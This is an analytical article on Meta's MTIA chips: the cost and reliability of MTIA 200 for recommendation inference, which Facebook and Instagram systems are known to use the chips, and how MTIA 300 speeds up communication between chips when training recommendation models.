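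Such a large saving is possible because electricity makes up little of the total cost. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Meta compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 for training recommendation models. The B200 did more work per watt, but buying the chips cost far more than powering them, so Meta favoured the MI350X for its lower total cost.

MTIA 200 is cheaper partly because it uses LPDDR instead of HBM. Meta also avoids some of the profit that a GPU supplier would charge, which ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists as one reason companies design their own chips. Some of the 44% saving may therefore come from the price Meta pays rather than from better engineering. Coburn and colleagues do not say what their total cost includes, and if it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, the saving might be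 smaller. Hundreds of people contributed to MTIA 200, but Meta can spread the design cost over a very large number of chips.

Meta has not named the GPU it used for comparison, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. A saving over a current GPU would be much more impressive than the same saving over one several years old. ServeTheHome's *Meta AI Acceleration in the Next-Gen Meta MTIA for Recommendation Inference* (2024) raised this problem when Meta showed performance results for the chip at the Hot Chips conference, noting that "we do not know what the baseline is". The 2025 paper does not name the GPU either. Meta also ran the tests itself, on its own models, so they are relevant to its own purchases, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

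### Why small chips suit uneven traffic

A Meta server with 24 MTIA 200 chips performs about as well as the company's server with eight large GPUs, so three chips do roughly the work of one GPU. Each pair of chips shares a module with a power limit of 220 watts, according to ServeTheHome.

Small chips make it easier to give each model the right amount of hardware. Suppose a model needs 1.2 GPUs at peak load. If it cannot share a GPU with another model, it takes up two, and 40% of their capacity is idle even at the peak. The same model would need 3.6 MTIA chips, so four would leave only 10% of their capacity idle. A model that needs much less than one GPU would waste an even larger share of the GPU's capacity.

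Some of Meta's recommendation models need only 10 million operations per sample and a few gigabytes of memory, while others need over a billion operations and up to 100 gigabytes. Traffic also rises and falls, so Meta has to reserve spare capacity for every model. Coburn and colleagues found that MTIA 200's advantage over GPUs was 5% to 90% greater in production than when they replayed recorded traffic offline. They attribute part of this difference to MTIA 200's smaller size, because a larger device wastes more capacity when it is underused.

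The small chips also helped Meta reserve less power for each rack, and it cut the amount by nearly 40% after six months in production. The first estimates had been too high because they relied on models that engineers had not yet optimised for the chip. A server with 24 small chips is also less likely to hit its power limit, because the chips rarely all reach peak load at once. Meta set the new limit at the higher of two figures. The first came from an experiment that loaded all 24 chips in a server with traffic from the two most demanding models, at the 90th percentile of the peak traffic per chip in production. The second was the 90th percentile of the power drawn by fully used production servers.

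The 24 chips in a server share two host processors, and when all the chips run simple models, the processors' memory cannot supply input data fast enough. Engineers eased this bottleneck by removing unnecessary copies and converting some 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, which halved the amount of data to transfer.

### Memory errors and faults

The LPDDR that Meta chose also lacks built-in error correction. Memory occasionally flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and server memory usually includes error-correcting code, extra information that lets the hardware detect and repair such errors. With this LPDDR, the chip's memory controller has to do that work, which reduces performance. Meta had little data on how often errors would occur at scale, and it waited until the chip was in use before deciding whether to turn correction on.

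Errors were too common to ignore, affecting 24% of a sample of 1,700 servers, usually on one card. Engineers then deliberately introduced errors to test their effects, and found that a single wrong bit in an embedding table or a lookup index could ruin the model's output.

They considered protecting only the most sensitive data, but could not find a good balance between speed and safety. Checking the data in software was too slow. They also asked whether Meta's products could tolerate occasional bad recommendations. The product teams could detect problems such as a sudden fall in ad revenue, but said so many errors would overwhelm the people investigating them.

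Meta turned the correction on, which reduced the chip's throughput by 10% to 15%. The comparisons with GPUs, including the 44% figure, already include this loss. With the correction off, the chip would do about 11% to 18% more work.

Meta could fix other faults more easily because it owned the design. In a 2024 stress test, about 1% of servers lost contact with an MTIA chip. The same fault affected about 0.1% of production servers running certain models under heavy load. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the host computer, while the host was waiting for other transfers that could not finish until the control processor finished. Engineers fixed the problem with a firmware update that moved the data onto the chip. Meta released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 200 across its data centres that year, compared with one or two a year for the GPUs it buys.

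### The limit on model complexity

Coburn and colleagues contradict themselves on how complex a model MTIA 200 can serve. In their discussion of memory, they write that 2 billion operations (2 GFLOPS) per sample "is unattainable for MTIA 2i", the chip's original name, because large layers would depend too heavily on the slow LPDDR and answers would take too long even with small batches. Near the end of the paper, they write that Meta "should be able to handle at least 2 GFLOPS/sample models" and that the chip has efficiently run HSTU ranking models with more than 10 billion operations per sample at small batch sizes.

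Both statements could be true of different models. HSTU applies the same parameters to each event in a user's history, so it does a lot of arithmetic per parameter read. A conventional model with 2 billion operations might have much larger layers and spend most of its time waiting for data from LPDDR. But the paper does not draw this distinction, and none of the nine models in its comparison exceeds 1 billion operations.

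Serving language models on MTIA 200 is even less feasible. Recommendation models have also grown. By 2026, Meta's ads ranking models needed around ten times as many operations per candidate as the most complex of the nine models in the comparison.

### Newer evidence from 2026

MTIA 200 now runs many more models than the nine in the comparison. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes code for the chip written in Triton, a programming language that also works on GPUs. Meta used this code in about 60 types of model, after tripling the number between the first and second quarters of 2025. On average, the code handled half of each model's layers. These figures do not compare the chip's cost with that of GPUs.

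In its March 2026 announcement of the newer chips, Meta wrote that its large-scale deployments had "demonstrated strong R&R inference capabilities", but it gave no updated saving for MTIA 200. The most recent published figure is still the 44% from 2025.

GPUs have improved since then, partly through better software. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an AI system that writes and tests the small programs that run on its chips. On Nvidia GPUs, the system raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an ads model that engineers had already heavily optimised, by more than 60%. If a GPU baseline improved by 60% and MTIA 200 did not improve, an advantage of 1.8 would shrink to about 1.1, and the saving would fall from 44% to 11%. This case is pessimistic because the 60% gain comes from one model and the system can also write code for MTIA. However, the only MTIA gain Meta reported was for training.

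Meta's next inference chip, MTIA 400, uses HBM instead of the cheap LPDDR memory that set MTIA 200 apart. It can read this memory at 9.4 terabytes a second, 46 times the speed of MTIA 200's LPDDR. ServeTheHome reports that it also has over 15 times MTIA 200's 16-bit arithmetic speed and five times its SRAM bandwidth. Meta built MTIA 400 largely for generative AI but added two kinds of cache for embedding tables, including one that keeps the most frequently used parts of the tables close to the chip.

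## Facebook and Instagram systems known to use MTIA

Andromeda, which selects candidate ads on Facebook and Instagram, appears to be the only product system that Meta has named as running on MTIA. Meta has also confirmed that MTIA runs some of its ads models and some of the models behind organic content, but has not named them. It has not disclosed whether several of its best-known recent systems use MTIA.

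| System | Purpose | Serving chips that Meta has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | Narrows the eligible ads to a few thousand | Nvidia, AMD and MTIA |
| Ads ranking models, as a category | Order the ads that remain | MTIA for some, without names |
| Organic recommendation models, as a category | Choose unpaid posts and videos | MTIA for some, without names |
| Adaptive Ranking Model | Ranks Instagram ads | GPUs, and "multiple hardware types" |
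| Meta Generative Recommender | Predicts suitable ads with language models | None |
| Reels ranking model released in 2026 | Orders short videos on Instagram | None |

### How Andromeda narrows the list of ads

Advertisers often let Meta decide who should see an ad. Matt Steiner, the Meta vice-president in charge of ads infrastructure, described the process to Sekar and Lyons in the interview *Meta VP Matt Steiner on Ads Infra, GPUs, MTIA, and LLM-Written Kernels*. When an advertiser creates an ad, Meta's systems add it to a list for each person who might see it. When one of them opens Instagram, an indexing system fetches that person's list, and Andromeda chooses which ads to pass on for ranking.

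According to Meta (2024), Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand. Generative AI is adding to the number of candidates. In a single month, over a million advertisers used Meta's tools to make more than 15 million ads. Meta's earlier retrieval systems handled the volume with separate models and many hand-written rules, which limited how far they could personalise the selection.

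Andromeda arranges ads in a hierarchy of groups so that it doesn't have to score every ad. Suppose there are 10 million ads in 100 groups, each containing 100 subgroups of 1,000 ads. The model scores the 100 groups and keeps the best ten. It then scores their 1,000 subgroups and keeps the best ten of those, which leaves 10,000 ads to score one by one. The search takes 11,100 evaluations instead of 10 million. These numbers are illustrative, since Meta has not published the real ones.

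The drawback is that a good ad may sit in a group that the model discards early. Meta trains the index and the retrieval model together so that the groups suit the model's predictions. It reports that this gives better precision (the share of selected ads that are suitable) and recall (the share of suitable ads that the search finds) than two-tower models and approximate nearest-neighbour search, a standard way to find similar items quickly.

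Andromeda also uses more complex models for high-value segments of ads, and it adjusts model complexity and the number of steps to the computing capacity available at that moment. Meta says this flexibility and the hierarchy together made inference ten times as efficient.

### Andromeda's hardware and reported gains

Meta designed the original model for Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU with a fast link. Steiner said retrieval is limited somewhat more by memory than by arithmetic, so Meta and Nvidia configured a custom version with plenty of high-bandwidth memory. Andromeda stores precomputed ad embeddings in Grace Hopper's local memory. The GPU then calculates the features that depend on both the user and the ad, over 100 times as fast as the older components that ran on CPUs. The complete model handled more than three times as many queries per second.

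Meta says that on Facebook and Instagram, the new system improved recall by 6% and ad quality by 8% "on selected segments". Meta did not name the segments or explain how it measured quality, so the 8% may be well above the average for all ads. Both gains came from the version on Grace Hopper, so they are evidence that the retrieval model works, but not of how well MTIA runs it.

It is less clear when Meta began using MTIA for Andromeda. The opening summary of the 2024 announcement mentions MTIA alongside Nvidia's Grace Hopper, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MTIA*, took this to mean that the system already ran on both. But the technical description covers only the Nvidia hardware, and the end of the announcement describes MTIA integration as future work. Meta expected that work, along with newer GPUs, to allow another thousandfold increase in model complexity.

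The first clear statement came in January 2026, when Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had extended Andromeda in the previous quarter "so it can now run on Nvidia, AMD, and MTIA", according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). She said the extension, "along with model innovations", had nearly tripled Andromeda's compute efficiency.

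It is unclear how much MTIA contributed to that improvement. If the model changes alone had doubled efficiency, the wider choice of chips would have added only a further factor of 1.5, and some of that would have come from AMD's chips. Li did not define compute efficiency or give the starting point. Li also did not say how much of Andromeda's traffic had moved to MTIA, so the statement that it "can" run on the chip could mean that MTIA handles most of its requests or very few.

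Li did not name the MTIA generation either, but it was almost certainly MTIA 200, because Meta was preparing MTIA 300 for training at the time and MTIA 400 had not reached its data centres. MTIA 200 seems poorly suited to the model, because it lacks the high-bandwidth memory that Steiner stressed was needed. Meta may run simpler versions of the model on MTIA 200, since Andromeda can already adjust its complexity, but Meta has not confirmed this.

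Meta changed ads retrieval again in the second quarter of 2026, when it introduced the Meta Generative Recommender. This system uses language models to predict the best ad by considering the ads and the user's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad individually. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that the first generative model was already working in the retrieval system and had brought "notable improvements" in ad performance. Li did not say which chips it uses. The January statement about MTIA may therefore not cover the newest part of ads retrieval, especially as MTIA 200 is too slow for ordinary language models.

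### GEM, the model that trains other models

GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is Meta's largest ads model. It learns to predict clicks and purchases from activity across Meta's apps, and Meta uses it to improve hundreds of smaller models that handle live requests. Steiner said that GEM is too large to serve effectively.

GEM combines two designs from Meta's other recommendation models. It applies attention to the user's history and a version of Wukong to other features, such as location and ad format. According to Meta (2025), GEM's layers alternate between the two, so the model can repeatedly use the full history instead of compressing it into a short summary at the start. GEM also learns across products, so it can use people's responses to video ads on Instagram, for example, to improve predictions for Facebook Feed.

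In August 2026, Meta described how it trains GEM on several thousand latest-generation GPUs. The model has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in its dense layers. Meta did not identify the GPUs, but at least some are probably Nvidia B200s, because PyTorch published tests of one of GEM's attention programs on B200 chips in Meta's clusters.

Much of the engineering deals with the uneven length of user histories, which range from hundreds to tens of thousands of events. Padding them to the same length would waste up to half the computation, so Meta wrote programs that process each history at its actual length. Meta also reports that GEM can divide a history into blocks of 64 events and compare events only within each block, with no loss of quality. For a history of 8,192 events, this reduces the number of pairs compared in each layer from about 67 million to about 524,000.

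Because histories vary in length, some GPUs also get more work than others. The busiest GPU had about 15% more work than the average at each step, and the rest had to wait for it. Meta now sorts small groups of examples by total length and combines the longest with the shortest, which raised training speed by 4%.

Some transfers between GPUs took up 24 of the units that a GPU uses for arithmetic, which could reduce efficiency by up to 15%. Meta moved most of this work to separate hardware on the GPU and the network, which left only one unit occupied and increased speed by about 5%.

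These and other changes doubled GEM's training efficiency to 20–25% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. Over 12 months, Meta also quadrupled the total computation it used for training. The August account does not mention MTIA. Meta trains some recommendation models on MTIA 300, including an unnamed production model with 150 billion parameters, but the published evidence indicates that GEM is trained on GPUs.

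### From GEM to the models that users meet

Meta transfers GEM's knowledge to the smaller models in two ways. GEM directly trains major models that use the same kinds of data as it does. For other models, GEM first trains an intermediate model for a particular area, which then trains the models that serve users. The August account covers only GEM's own training, but Meta had described both methods in November 2025.

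The main technique is knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the predictions of a larger "teacher" model as well as from what users did. If a user ignores two ads, both are recorded as no click. GEM, the teacher, might have predicted a 4% chance of a click for one ad and 0.1% for the other, which gives the student more information than the two identical records.

Predictions from GEM, the teacher model, can be out of date by the time the student model uses them, because GEM takes time to train and run. GEM may also predict a different outcome from the student, such as clicks instead of purchases. Meta therefore adds a small component, the Student Adapter, that uses the latest outcomes to correct GEM's predictions before the student learns from them.

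In addition to distillation, GEM can supply embeddings that a smaller model uses as features, and the smaller model can reuse selected parts of a larger one without requiring all of its computation. Meta says its methods together are twice as effective as standard distillation, but does not explain how it measured this.

In the second quarter of 2025, GEM increased ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed. It did so through the smaller models trained with its help. Meta has not published a list of the chips that run these models, but some probably run on MTIA. GEM now influences models throughout the ads system, and Meta has said since 2024 that MTIA 200 serves ads ranking models on both apps, including the unnamed major ads model that its engineers spent eight months tuning. However, Meta has not identified any model that was trained with GEM's help and runs on MTIA.

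Meta can train the teacher on GPUs and still use other chips for the students. GEM's predictions and embeddings are numbers, so a student can learn from them regardless of which chip will later run it. If a student reuses parts of GEM, however, MTIA would need its own efficient code for those parts.

### The Adaptive Ranking Model

Meta has published more about the Adaptive Ranking Model than about any other model derived from GEM. Steiner called it a distilled, roughly trillion-parameter variant of GEM that keeps much more of the original than earlier student models did. It uses more computation for people with long histories of interacting with brands, because these can reveal habits such as buying a similar present every September.

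The evidence suggests that the model runs on GPUs. Meta (2026) describes a "multi-card GPU serving infrastructure" and adjusts the number of servers according to how busy the GPUs' arithmetic units are. Meta also prepares the input data on GPU servers. It says the model runs on "multiple hardware types", which could include MTIA but could equally mean different kinds of GPU.

In the January call, Li described a new ads model for Instagram Feed, Stories and Reels. This was apparently the Adaptive Ranking Model, since the launch date and reported gain match. In the same speech, Li named the three types of chip that can run Andromeda, but did not connect the new model with MTIA.

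Any list of ads models and their chips would also go out of date quickly, because Meta is merging the models. Its Lattice programme combined the ads models for Facebook Feed and video in early 2025, then added Facebook Stories and other parts of the app later that year. Meta planned to merge more models in 2026 than in the previous two years combined. Merging reduces memory use and repeated computation, but a merged model may need different hardware from the models it replaces.

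### Feed, Reels and other organic recommendations

Meta says its MTIA inference chips handle recommendations for organic content as well as ads. Organic content could include Facebook Feed, Instagram Feed, Reels and Threads, but Meta does not say which of these use MTIA or how it divides the chips between organic content and ads.

The most prominent organic system of 2026 was a new ranking model for Reels, which Meta called its largest ranking improvement in a single release. The model had faster inference and used more of each person's history, and it increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. In July, Meta was extending the approach to Feed, with similar early results. Meta did not say which chips it used for either product. The faster inference could have come from new hardware, better software or a more efficient model.

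Meta had earlier reported, also without mentioning the hardware, that changes in the last quarter of 2025 increased views of organic posts and videos on Facebook by 7% and time spent on Threads by 20%.

Meta ranks at least some unpaid posts on purchased chips. Chen and colleagues, for example, used Nvidia GPUs in their production tests on such posts. The same models may also run on MTIA, since Meta says it can deploy a production model on GPUs and MTIA at the same time.

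### Why MTIA's share of decisions is unknown

Nobody outside Meta can calculate what share of Facebook and Instagram recommendations is computed on MTIA. Rijo reached the same conclusion about ads, because Meta has not published which chips serve each of the models that learn from GEM. Even a full list of which chips serve each model would not be enough to calculate the share, because a model may run on several types of chip and Meta does not publish how it splits traffic between them.

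The number of chips gives only a rough idea of MTIA's capacity. The "hundreds of thousands" that Meta reports could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000 chips. At three MTIA 200 chips to one GPU, that would equal about 67,000 to 300,000 GPUs. Estimating MTIA's share of recommendation serving would also require knowing how many GPUs Meta uses for it and how busy each type of chip is, and Meta has not published either figure.

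Request counts also do not measure how much work MTIA chips do. Meta (2026) says that KernelEvolve optimises code that serves trillions of inference requests a day. That total covers several types of chip, and one request may require far more work than another.

A decision "made on MTIA" could also mean several things, because a single ads request can pass through several families of models, which may run on different hardware. Suppose that MTIA handled retrieval for half of all requests and, independently, ranking for half. A quarter of requests would then use MTIA for both stages, half for one, and a quarter for neither. MTIA's share would be 25% if one counted only requests it handled entirely, 50% if one counted individual stages, and 75% if one counted requests that used it at any point.

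## Training recommendation models on MTIA 300

Training a recommendation model requires dozens or hundreds of chips to exchange data several times in every step, whereas a chip serving recommendations works largely on its own. MTIA 300, which Meta already uses to train these models, was Meta's first chip with network connections built into the package.

Communication between chips takes up more of the training time as these models grow, according to *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software that manages this communication. A chip's arithmetic units can sit idle while it waits for data from other chips, and faster arithmetic would not shorten the wait.

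### What the chips exchange in one step

The exchanges are necessary because the embedding tables are too big for one chip. Meta has trained a production model with 150 billion parameters on MTIA 300. If the tables hold 99% of those parameters, at two bytes each, they would take up 297 gigabytes. MTIA 300 has 216 gigabytes of memory, and training also needs space for other values. The dense layers, with the remaining 1.5 billion parameters, would take up only 3 gigabytes.

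Engineers therefore split the tables among the chips and give every chip a full copy of the dense layers. Each chip also gets its own share of the training examples. But an example usually needs rows from many tables, and most of those are on other chips. A typical step goes like this:

1. Each chip sends the identifiers in its examples, such as post IDs, to the chips that hold the matching tables.
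2. Those chips look up the rows and send the results back.
3. Each chip runs the dense layers on its own examples and works out how each parameter should change. These proposed changes are called gradients.
4. The chips send the gradients for the embeddings to the chips that hold the tables, which update the rows.
5. The chips add up their gradients for the dense layers, so that every copy of those layers changes in the same way.

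Engineers call a communication step that involves a whole group of chips a collective. Training a recommendation model relies mainly on three of them.

| Collective | What each chip does | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| AllToAll | Sends different data to every other chip | Moves identifiers, embeddings and their gradients |
| AllReduce | Contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of everyone's lists | Adds up the gradients for the dense layers |
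| AllGather | Contributes one piece of data and receives everyone's pieces | Shares results during the parameter update |

For example, if four chips calculate gradients of 2, 4, −1 and 3 for the same dense parameter, an AllReduce gives all four chips the sum, 8. Bland and colleagues associate AllGather with the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses gradients to update the parameters. They do not describe what data the AllGather transfers, but in a common method, each chip updates a fraction of the dense parameters and then sends the new values to the other chips.

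AllToAll takes the most time. The amount of data it sends varies, because one user may have liked three posts and another three hundred, so the chips use AllToAllv, a version that allows messages of different sizes. AllToAll is also hard to run at the same time as other work, because the dense layers that combine features can't start until the embeddings arrive. Adding up gradients is easier to overlap, since the chips can begin on those for one dense layer while they are still calculating those for the next.

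### A chip with its own network

MTIA 300 has a lot of memory bandwidth and network capacity relative to its arithmetic speed. Its peak speed is about 600 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to specifications in The Decoder, or roughly 60% of the peak of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. But it reads memory at 6.1 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100.

A grid of 72 processing elements on a single compute chiplet does the arithmetic. ServeTheHome reports that this chiplet is made with a 3-nanometre process, while the input and output circuits use a cheaper 5-nanometre one. Each processing element has a unit for multiplying matrices, another for functions such as the sigmoid, and two small processors for everything else. The grid includes some spare elements, so Meta can still use a chip with a few defects.

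MTIA 300 has twelve network interfaces inside its package, six on each of two networking chiplets. Each interface carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, so together they can send 1.2 terabytes a second. In a typical GPU server, by contrast, data leaves the GPU over a general-purpose connection called PCIe and passes through a separate network card.

Sixteen chips in a rack form a scale-up domain, a group joined by the fastest network. A slower scale-out network connects the racks at 200 gigabytes a second per chip. Krishnamurthy and Bland note that because both networks use the same interfaces, Meta can change the balance between them by reconfiguring the network, without a new chip.

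MTIA 300's more unusual feature is its 16 message engines, which run the collectives and leave the compute grid free. On a GPU, the standard communication library, Nvidia's NCCL, runs on the same units that do the model's arithmetic, so the two compete for those units. Each message engine has a small processor that works through a list of instructions, a connection to the network interfaces, and a circuit that copies and adds data.

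That last circuit, which Meta calls near-memory compute, sits at the edge of the chip, close to the memory. It does the simple additions that make up most of an AllReduce, so the numbers don't have to go to the compute grid and take up capacity there. The 16 circuits can together process 2.8 terabytes a second, more than twice what the network can deliver, so the additions should not delay the traffic.

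The circuits accept 16-bit and 32-bit numbers but always add in 32 bits, then round the result if necessary. This matters for ads models because small numerical errors easily damage their predictions. Meta also uses some of the network capacity to send values at higher precision. Moving from 16 to 32 bits doubles the traffic, which would be harder to handle on a slower network.

The MTIA 300's large memory lets each chip work on more examples at a time, so Meta needs fewer chips for a job and they communicate less often. Each chip also has its own host processor, whereas 24 MTIA 200 chips share two. The host can reduce the chip's load by taking over parts of the parameter update that need careful arithmetic.

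### One AllReduce from start to finish

The Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL) translates requests from PyTorch, which Meta's engineers use to write their models, into instructions for the message engines. It plans each collective operation in full before the chip starts it. One such operation is summing the gradients that four chips have each calculated for a dense layer.

The host processor first chooses a method, such as a ring, in which each chip sends data only to the next one. HCCL reserves the network connections it needs, then writes a plan listing every send, receive and addition, and the order in which they must happen. It divides the plan into several parts, called subgraphs, and copies them to the chip's memory, after which the host has nothing more to do.

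A control core on the chip holds the AllReduce until the gradients are ready, then hands the subgraphs to the message engines, which can work on them at the same time. HCCL often splits one AllReduce into several rings, each with a share of the data, because a single engine could not keep all the network interfaces busy.

Each chip now divides its gradients into four blocks and sends one to its neighbour. When a block arrives, the near-memory circuit adds the chip's own values for that block, and the engine sends the result to the next chip. After three rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one block. The chips then pass these blocks around the ring for three more rounds, until all four chips have all the finished blocks.

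Each chip has sent six blocks, or one and a half times its original data. For *n* chips, the ratio is 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, which never reaches two, so adding chips to a ring hardly increases the amount each one sends. In a rack of 16, each chip would send about 5.6 gigabytes for the 3 gigabytes of gradients in the earlier example. This would take about 6 milliseconds at the highest speed Meta has measured within a rack.

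If a message engine sends a block before the receiving chip is ready, the receiving interface rejects it, and the sender waits longer before each retry. To avoid this, HCCL can make the sender wait for a signal that the receiver has prepared a space. Only the first transfer needs this signal if the rest of the plan guarantees that enough spaces will be available.

MTIA 300 also sends instructions to the network interface faster than usual. Normally, a processor writes an instruction to memory and notifies the interface, which then fetches it. On MTIA 300, the message engine writes the instruction directly into the interface, which saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation. But the interface needs room to store the instructions, which limits how many connections a chip can have open. Bland and colleagues say that Meta's workloads stay well below this limit.

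### Eight links or ten within the rack

Bland and colleagues measured up to 940 gigabytes a second for collectives within a rack, which seems inconsistent with their description of the hardware. They say each chip uses eight interfaces within the rack and two to connect to other racks, with two in reserve. Eight interfaces can carry only 800 gigabytes a second.

Meta's other publications imply that ten of the twelve interfaces serve the rack. Krishnamurthy and Bland give a speed of up to 1 terabyte a second within the rack and another 200 gigabytes a second between racks, which together would use all twelve. The specifications Meta published in March 2026 give the same two figures.

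The comparison with Nvidia's hardware also suggests that MTIA 300 has ten interfaces. Bland and colleagues write that it has 2.2 times the scale-up bandwidth of an H100. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other GPUs in its server, so the figure for MTIA 300 would be 990. With eight interfaces, the ratio would be about 1.8.

The paper calls the arrangement with eight interfaces the "initial configuration", so Meta probably added the two spare interfaces to the rack network later without updating the description. The two interfaces meant for other racks may instead have carried some of the test traffic, since the paper compares the 940 gigabytes with a combined total of 1 terabyte. But it also says that small jobs within one rack used only the scale-up network. The evidence therefore favors ten interfaces on the rack network, which would mean that the collectives reached 94% of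 the theoretical maximum.

Bland and colleagues ran each collective 1,000 times in a row, after 100 warm-up runs. Their measurements exclude the time for planning the collective, copying the plan to the chip and scheduling it. They argue that in real training the chip does this in advance, while it is busy with other work. They found no delay from planning on the host in the recommendation workloads they examined.

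### Traffic between racks

An AllToAll slows down considerably once a job needs more than one rack. With 32 chips in two racks, half of each chip's data has to go to the other rack over links that carry 200 gigabytes a second, which limits the whole exchange to about 400 gigabytes a second. With 128 chips in eight racks, seven-eighths of the data has to leave the rack, and the limit falls to about 229 gigabytes a second. Routing can't avoid this limit, because every chip has to send different data to every other chip.

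AllGather depends less on the slow links between racks, because all the chips need the same data. HCCL can send one copy of each piece to a rack, where the chips share it over their faster network. With 128 chips, each chip has to receive 127 pieces. If the 16 chips in a rack divide up the pieces from outside, each receives 7 over the slow links and the other 120 from chips in its own rack. Bland and colleagues measured 838 gigabytes a second for an AllGather on 128 chips, more than four times the speed of the links between racks.

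This makes the size of the rack important. Meta gave MTIA 300 more bandwidth between racks than its successors, partly because it connects only 16 chips at full speed and partly because recommendation models send so much data to every chip. Putting related tables in the same rack could also help, but the measurements in *HCCL* cover the speed of the collectives, not the placement of the tables.

### Computing and communicating at the same time

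Bland and colleagues tested whether the message engines leave the compute grid free by running a large matrix multiplication on 16 chips while the same chips performed 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication slowed by up to about 0.5%, and the collectives ran about as fast as they did alone. Bland and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the network interfaces, which use the same memory as the compute grid.

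The test was easy in that respect because a large matrix multiplication can tolerate some competition for memory, while embedding lookups depend on memory much more heavily. Network interfaces sending and receiving 1 terabyte per second each way could use about a third of the chip's memory bandwidth, and lookups running at the same time might slow down by much more than 0.5%.

Meta contrasts the result with GPUs, which it says can lose over 20% of their computing speed during communication. It does not name the GPU or describe the test. The loss also depends on the software, because NCCL can use fewer of the GPU's arithmetic units, though this slows communication somewhat. Meta has reduced the loss on the GPUs that train GEM. The 20% figure is therefore better read as a possible loss than as the usual one.

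### Where GPUs are still faster

For small messages, an H100 with NCCL tends to outperform MTIA 300 with HCCL. Bland and colleagues found the clearest advantage for MTIA 300 with 16 or more chips, or with messages over 16 megabytes. They attribute this advantage to MTIA 300's higher bandwidth and to its fast network, which connects more chips than the eight GPUs usually found in an H100 server.

Preparing a small message can take longer than sending it. In a test of a tiny copy task, the message engine took 1.1 microseconds to do the work, and the control core took another 2.9 microseconds to dispatch it. Such a delay hardly affects a large AllReduce that lasts several milliseconds.

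This weakness probably has little effect on training. Bland and colleagues recorded the collectives in two real recommendation workloads, one on 40 chips and one on 256, and found that most were medium or large. It would matter more for inference, where chips exchange small amounts of data and a user is waiting.

HCCL has faster methods for that case. The processing elements can bypass the control core and message engines, send instructions directly to the network interfaces, and complete a small AllReduce or AllToAllv in under 6 microseconds. Communication starts sooner this way, but it is no longer separate from computing.

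Another method still uses the message engines but starts the collective early, so that it is already waiting when the data is ready. In one example, a collective occupied a message engine for 123 microseconds but delayed the computation by only 31. Meta developed these methods partly for its later inference chips.

### Why communication became 3.9 times faster

In the most relevant comparison, which used the production model with 150 billion parameters, total communication time was 3.9 times shorter on 40 MTIA 300 chips than on what Meta calls "the equivalent GPU cluster". This is better evidence than a benchmark of a single collective operation, because the messages have the sizes and irregularities of a real model.

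Meta does not say which GPUs it used here either. If they were H100s, which its researchers used for their other comparisons, the difference in network speed could explain most of the result. Each GPU in Meta's large H100 clusters had a link to other servers that carried 50 gigabytes a second. MTIA 300 has 200 gigabytes a second between racks, four times as much.

Forty GPUs would fill five servers, so about 80% of the data in an AllToAll would use the slower links. Forty MTIA chips need at least three racks. If they fill two racks and half of a third, the chips in the full racks send 60% of their data outside their rack, and the others send 80%. The exchange isn't finished until the chips in the half-filled rack are done, and they send the same share as the GPUs over links that are four times as fast. By this rough estimate, an AllToAll would be about four times faster on MTIA 300, even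 without the message engines.

A GPU cluster with faster links would narrow the gap. The 3.9 figure is therefore a comparison of two complete systems, including their networks, and Meta has not published how much each part contributes.

### From faster communication to faster training

Training as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of 3.9, because communication is only part of each step and some of it overlaps with computation. Communication lengthens a step only when the chips wait for data and do nothing else.

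Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds on the GPUs, with 70 milliseconds of computation and 30 of exposed communication. These numbers are invented, since Meta has not published the real ones. If the exposed communication becomes 3.9 times shorter, it falls to 7.7 milliseconds. The step then takes 77.7 milliseconds, so training is about 1.3 times faster.

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

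| Exposed communication, share of the step | Speedup of the whole step |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 times |
| 30% | 1.29 times |
| 50% | 1.59 times |
| 70% | 2.09 times |

The gain could be somewhat larger if faster communication also overlaps with computation. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which all communication overlaps with computation and a step takes as long as the slower of the two on the slowest chip. With 70 milliseconds of computation and 100 of communication, the step takes 100 milliseconds. If communication falls to about 26 milliseconds, the step takes 70 and training is 1.43 times faster, which is the most that faster communication alone can achieve in this example.

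All these figures also assume that both chips compute equally fast. MTIA 300 has a lower peak arithmetic speed than an H100, so a model with large dense layers might lose some of the time it saves on communication. But recommendation models often use only a small share of a chip's peak speed, and operations that depend on memory could run faster on MTIA 300.

### Overall speed and the 1.8-times claim

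According to ServeTheHome's live report on Meta's presentation at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, MTIA 300 "achieves parity with GPUs at a competitive TCO" (total cost of ownership). The report does not name the GPU or give a cost. It also mentions a speedup of more than 1.8 times in the forward and backward passes, the parts of a training step that make predictions and calculate gradients.

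MTIA 300 is unlikely to train complete models 1.8 times as fast as the GPU in the comparison, because "parity" would then be an odd description. The 1.8 may refer to individual operations that depend on memory, such as looking up embedding rows in the forward pass and processing their gradients in the backward pass. ServeTheHome attributes the gain to the chip's memory and cache bandwidth as well as its purpose-built units. MTIA 300 also has 1.8 times the memory bandwidth of a standard H100, so a lookup that spends nearly all its time reading memory would run about 1.8 times as fast as on an H100.

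That explanation fits the numbers, but Meta may have measured something else, such as the two passes without the communication between them. It would be a mistake to multiply the 1.8 by the 3.9, or to treat either as MTIA 300's training speed.

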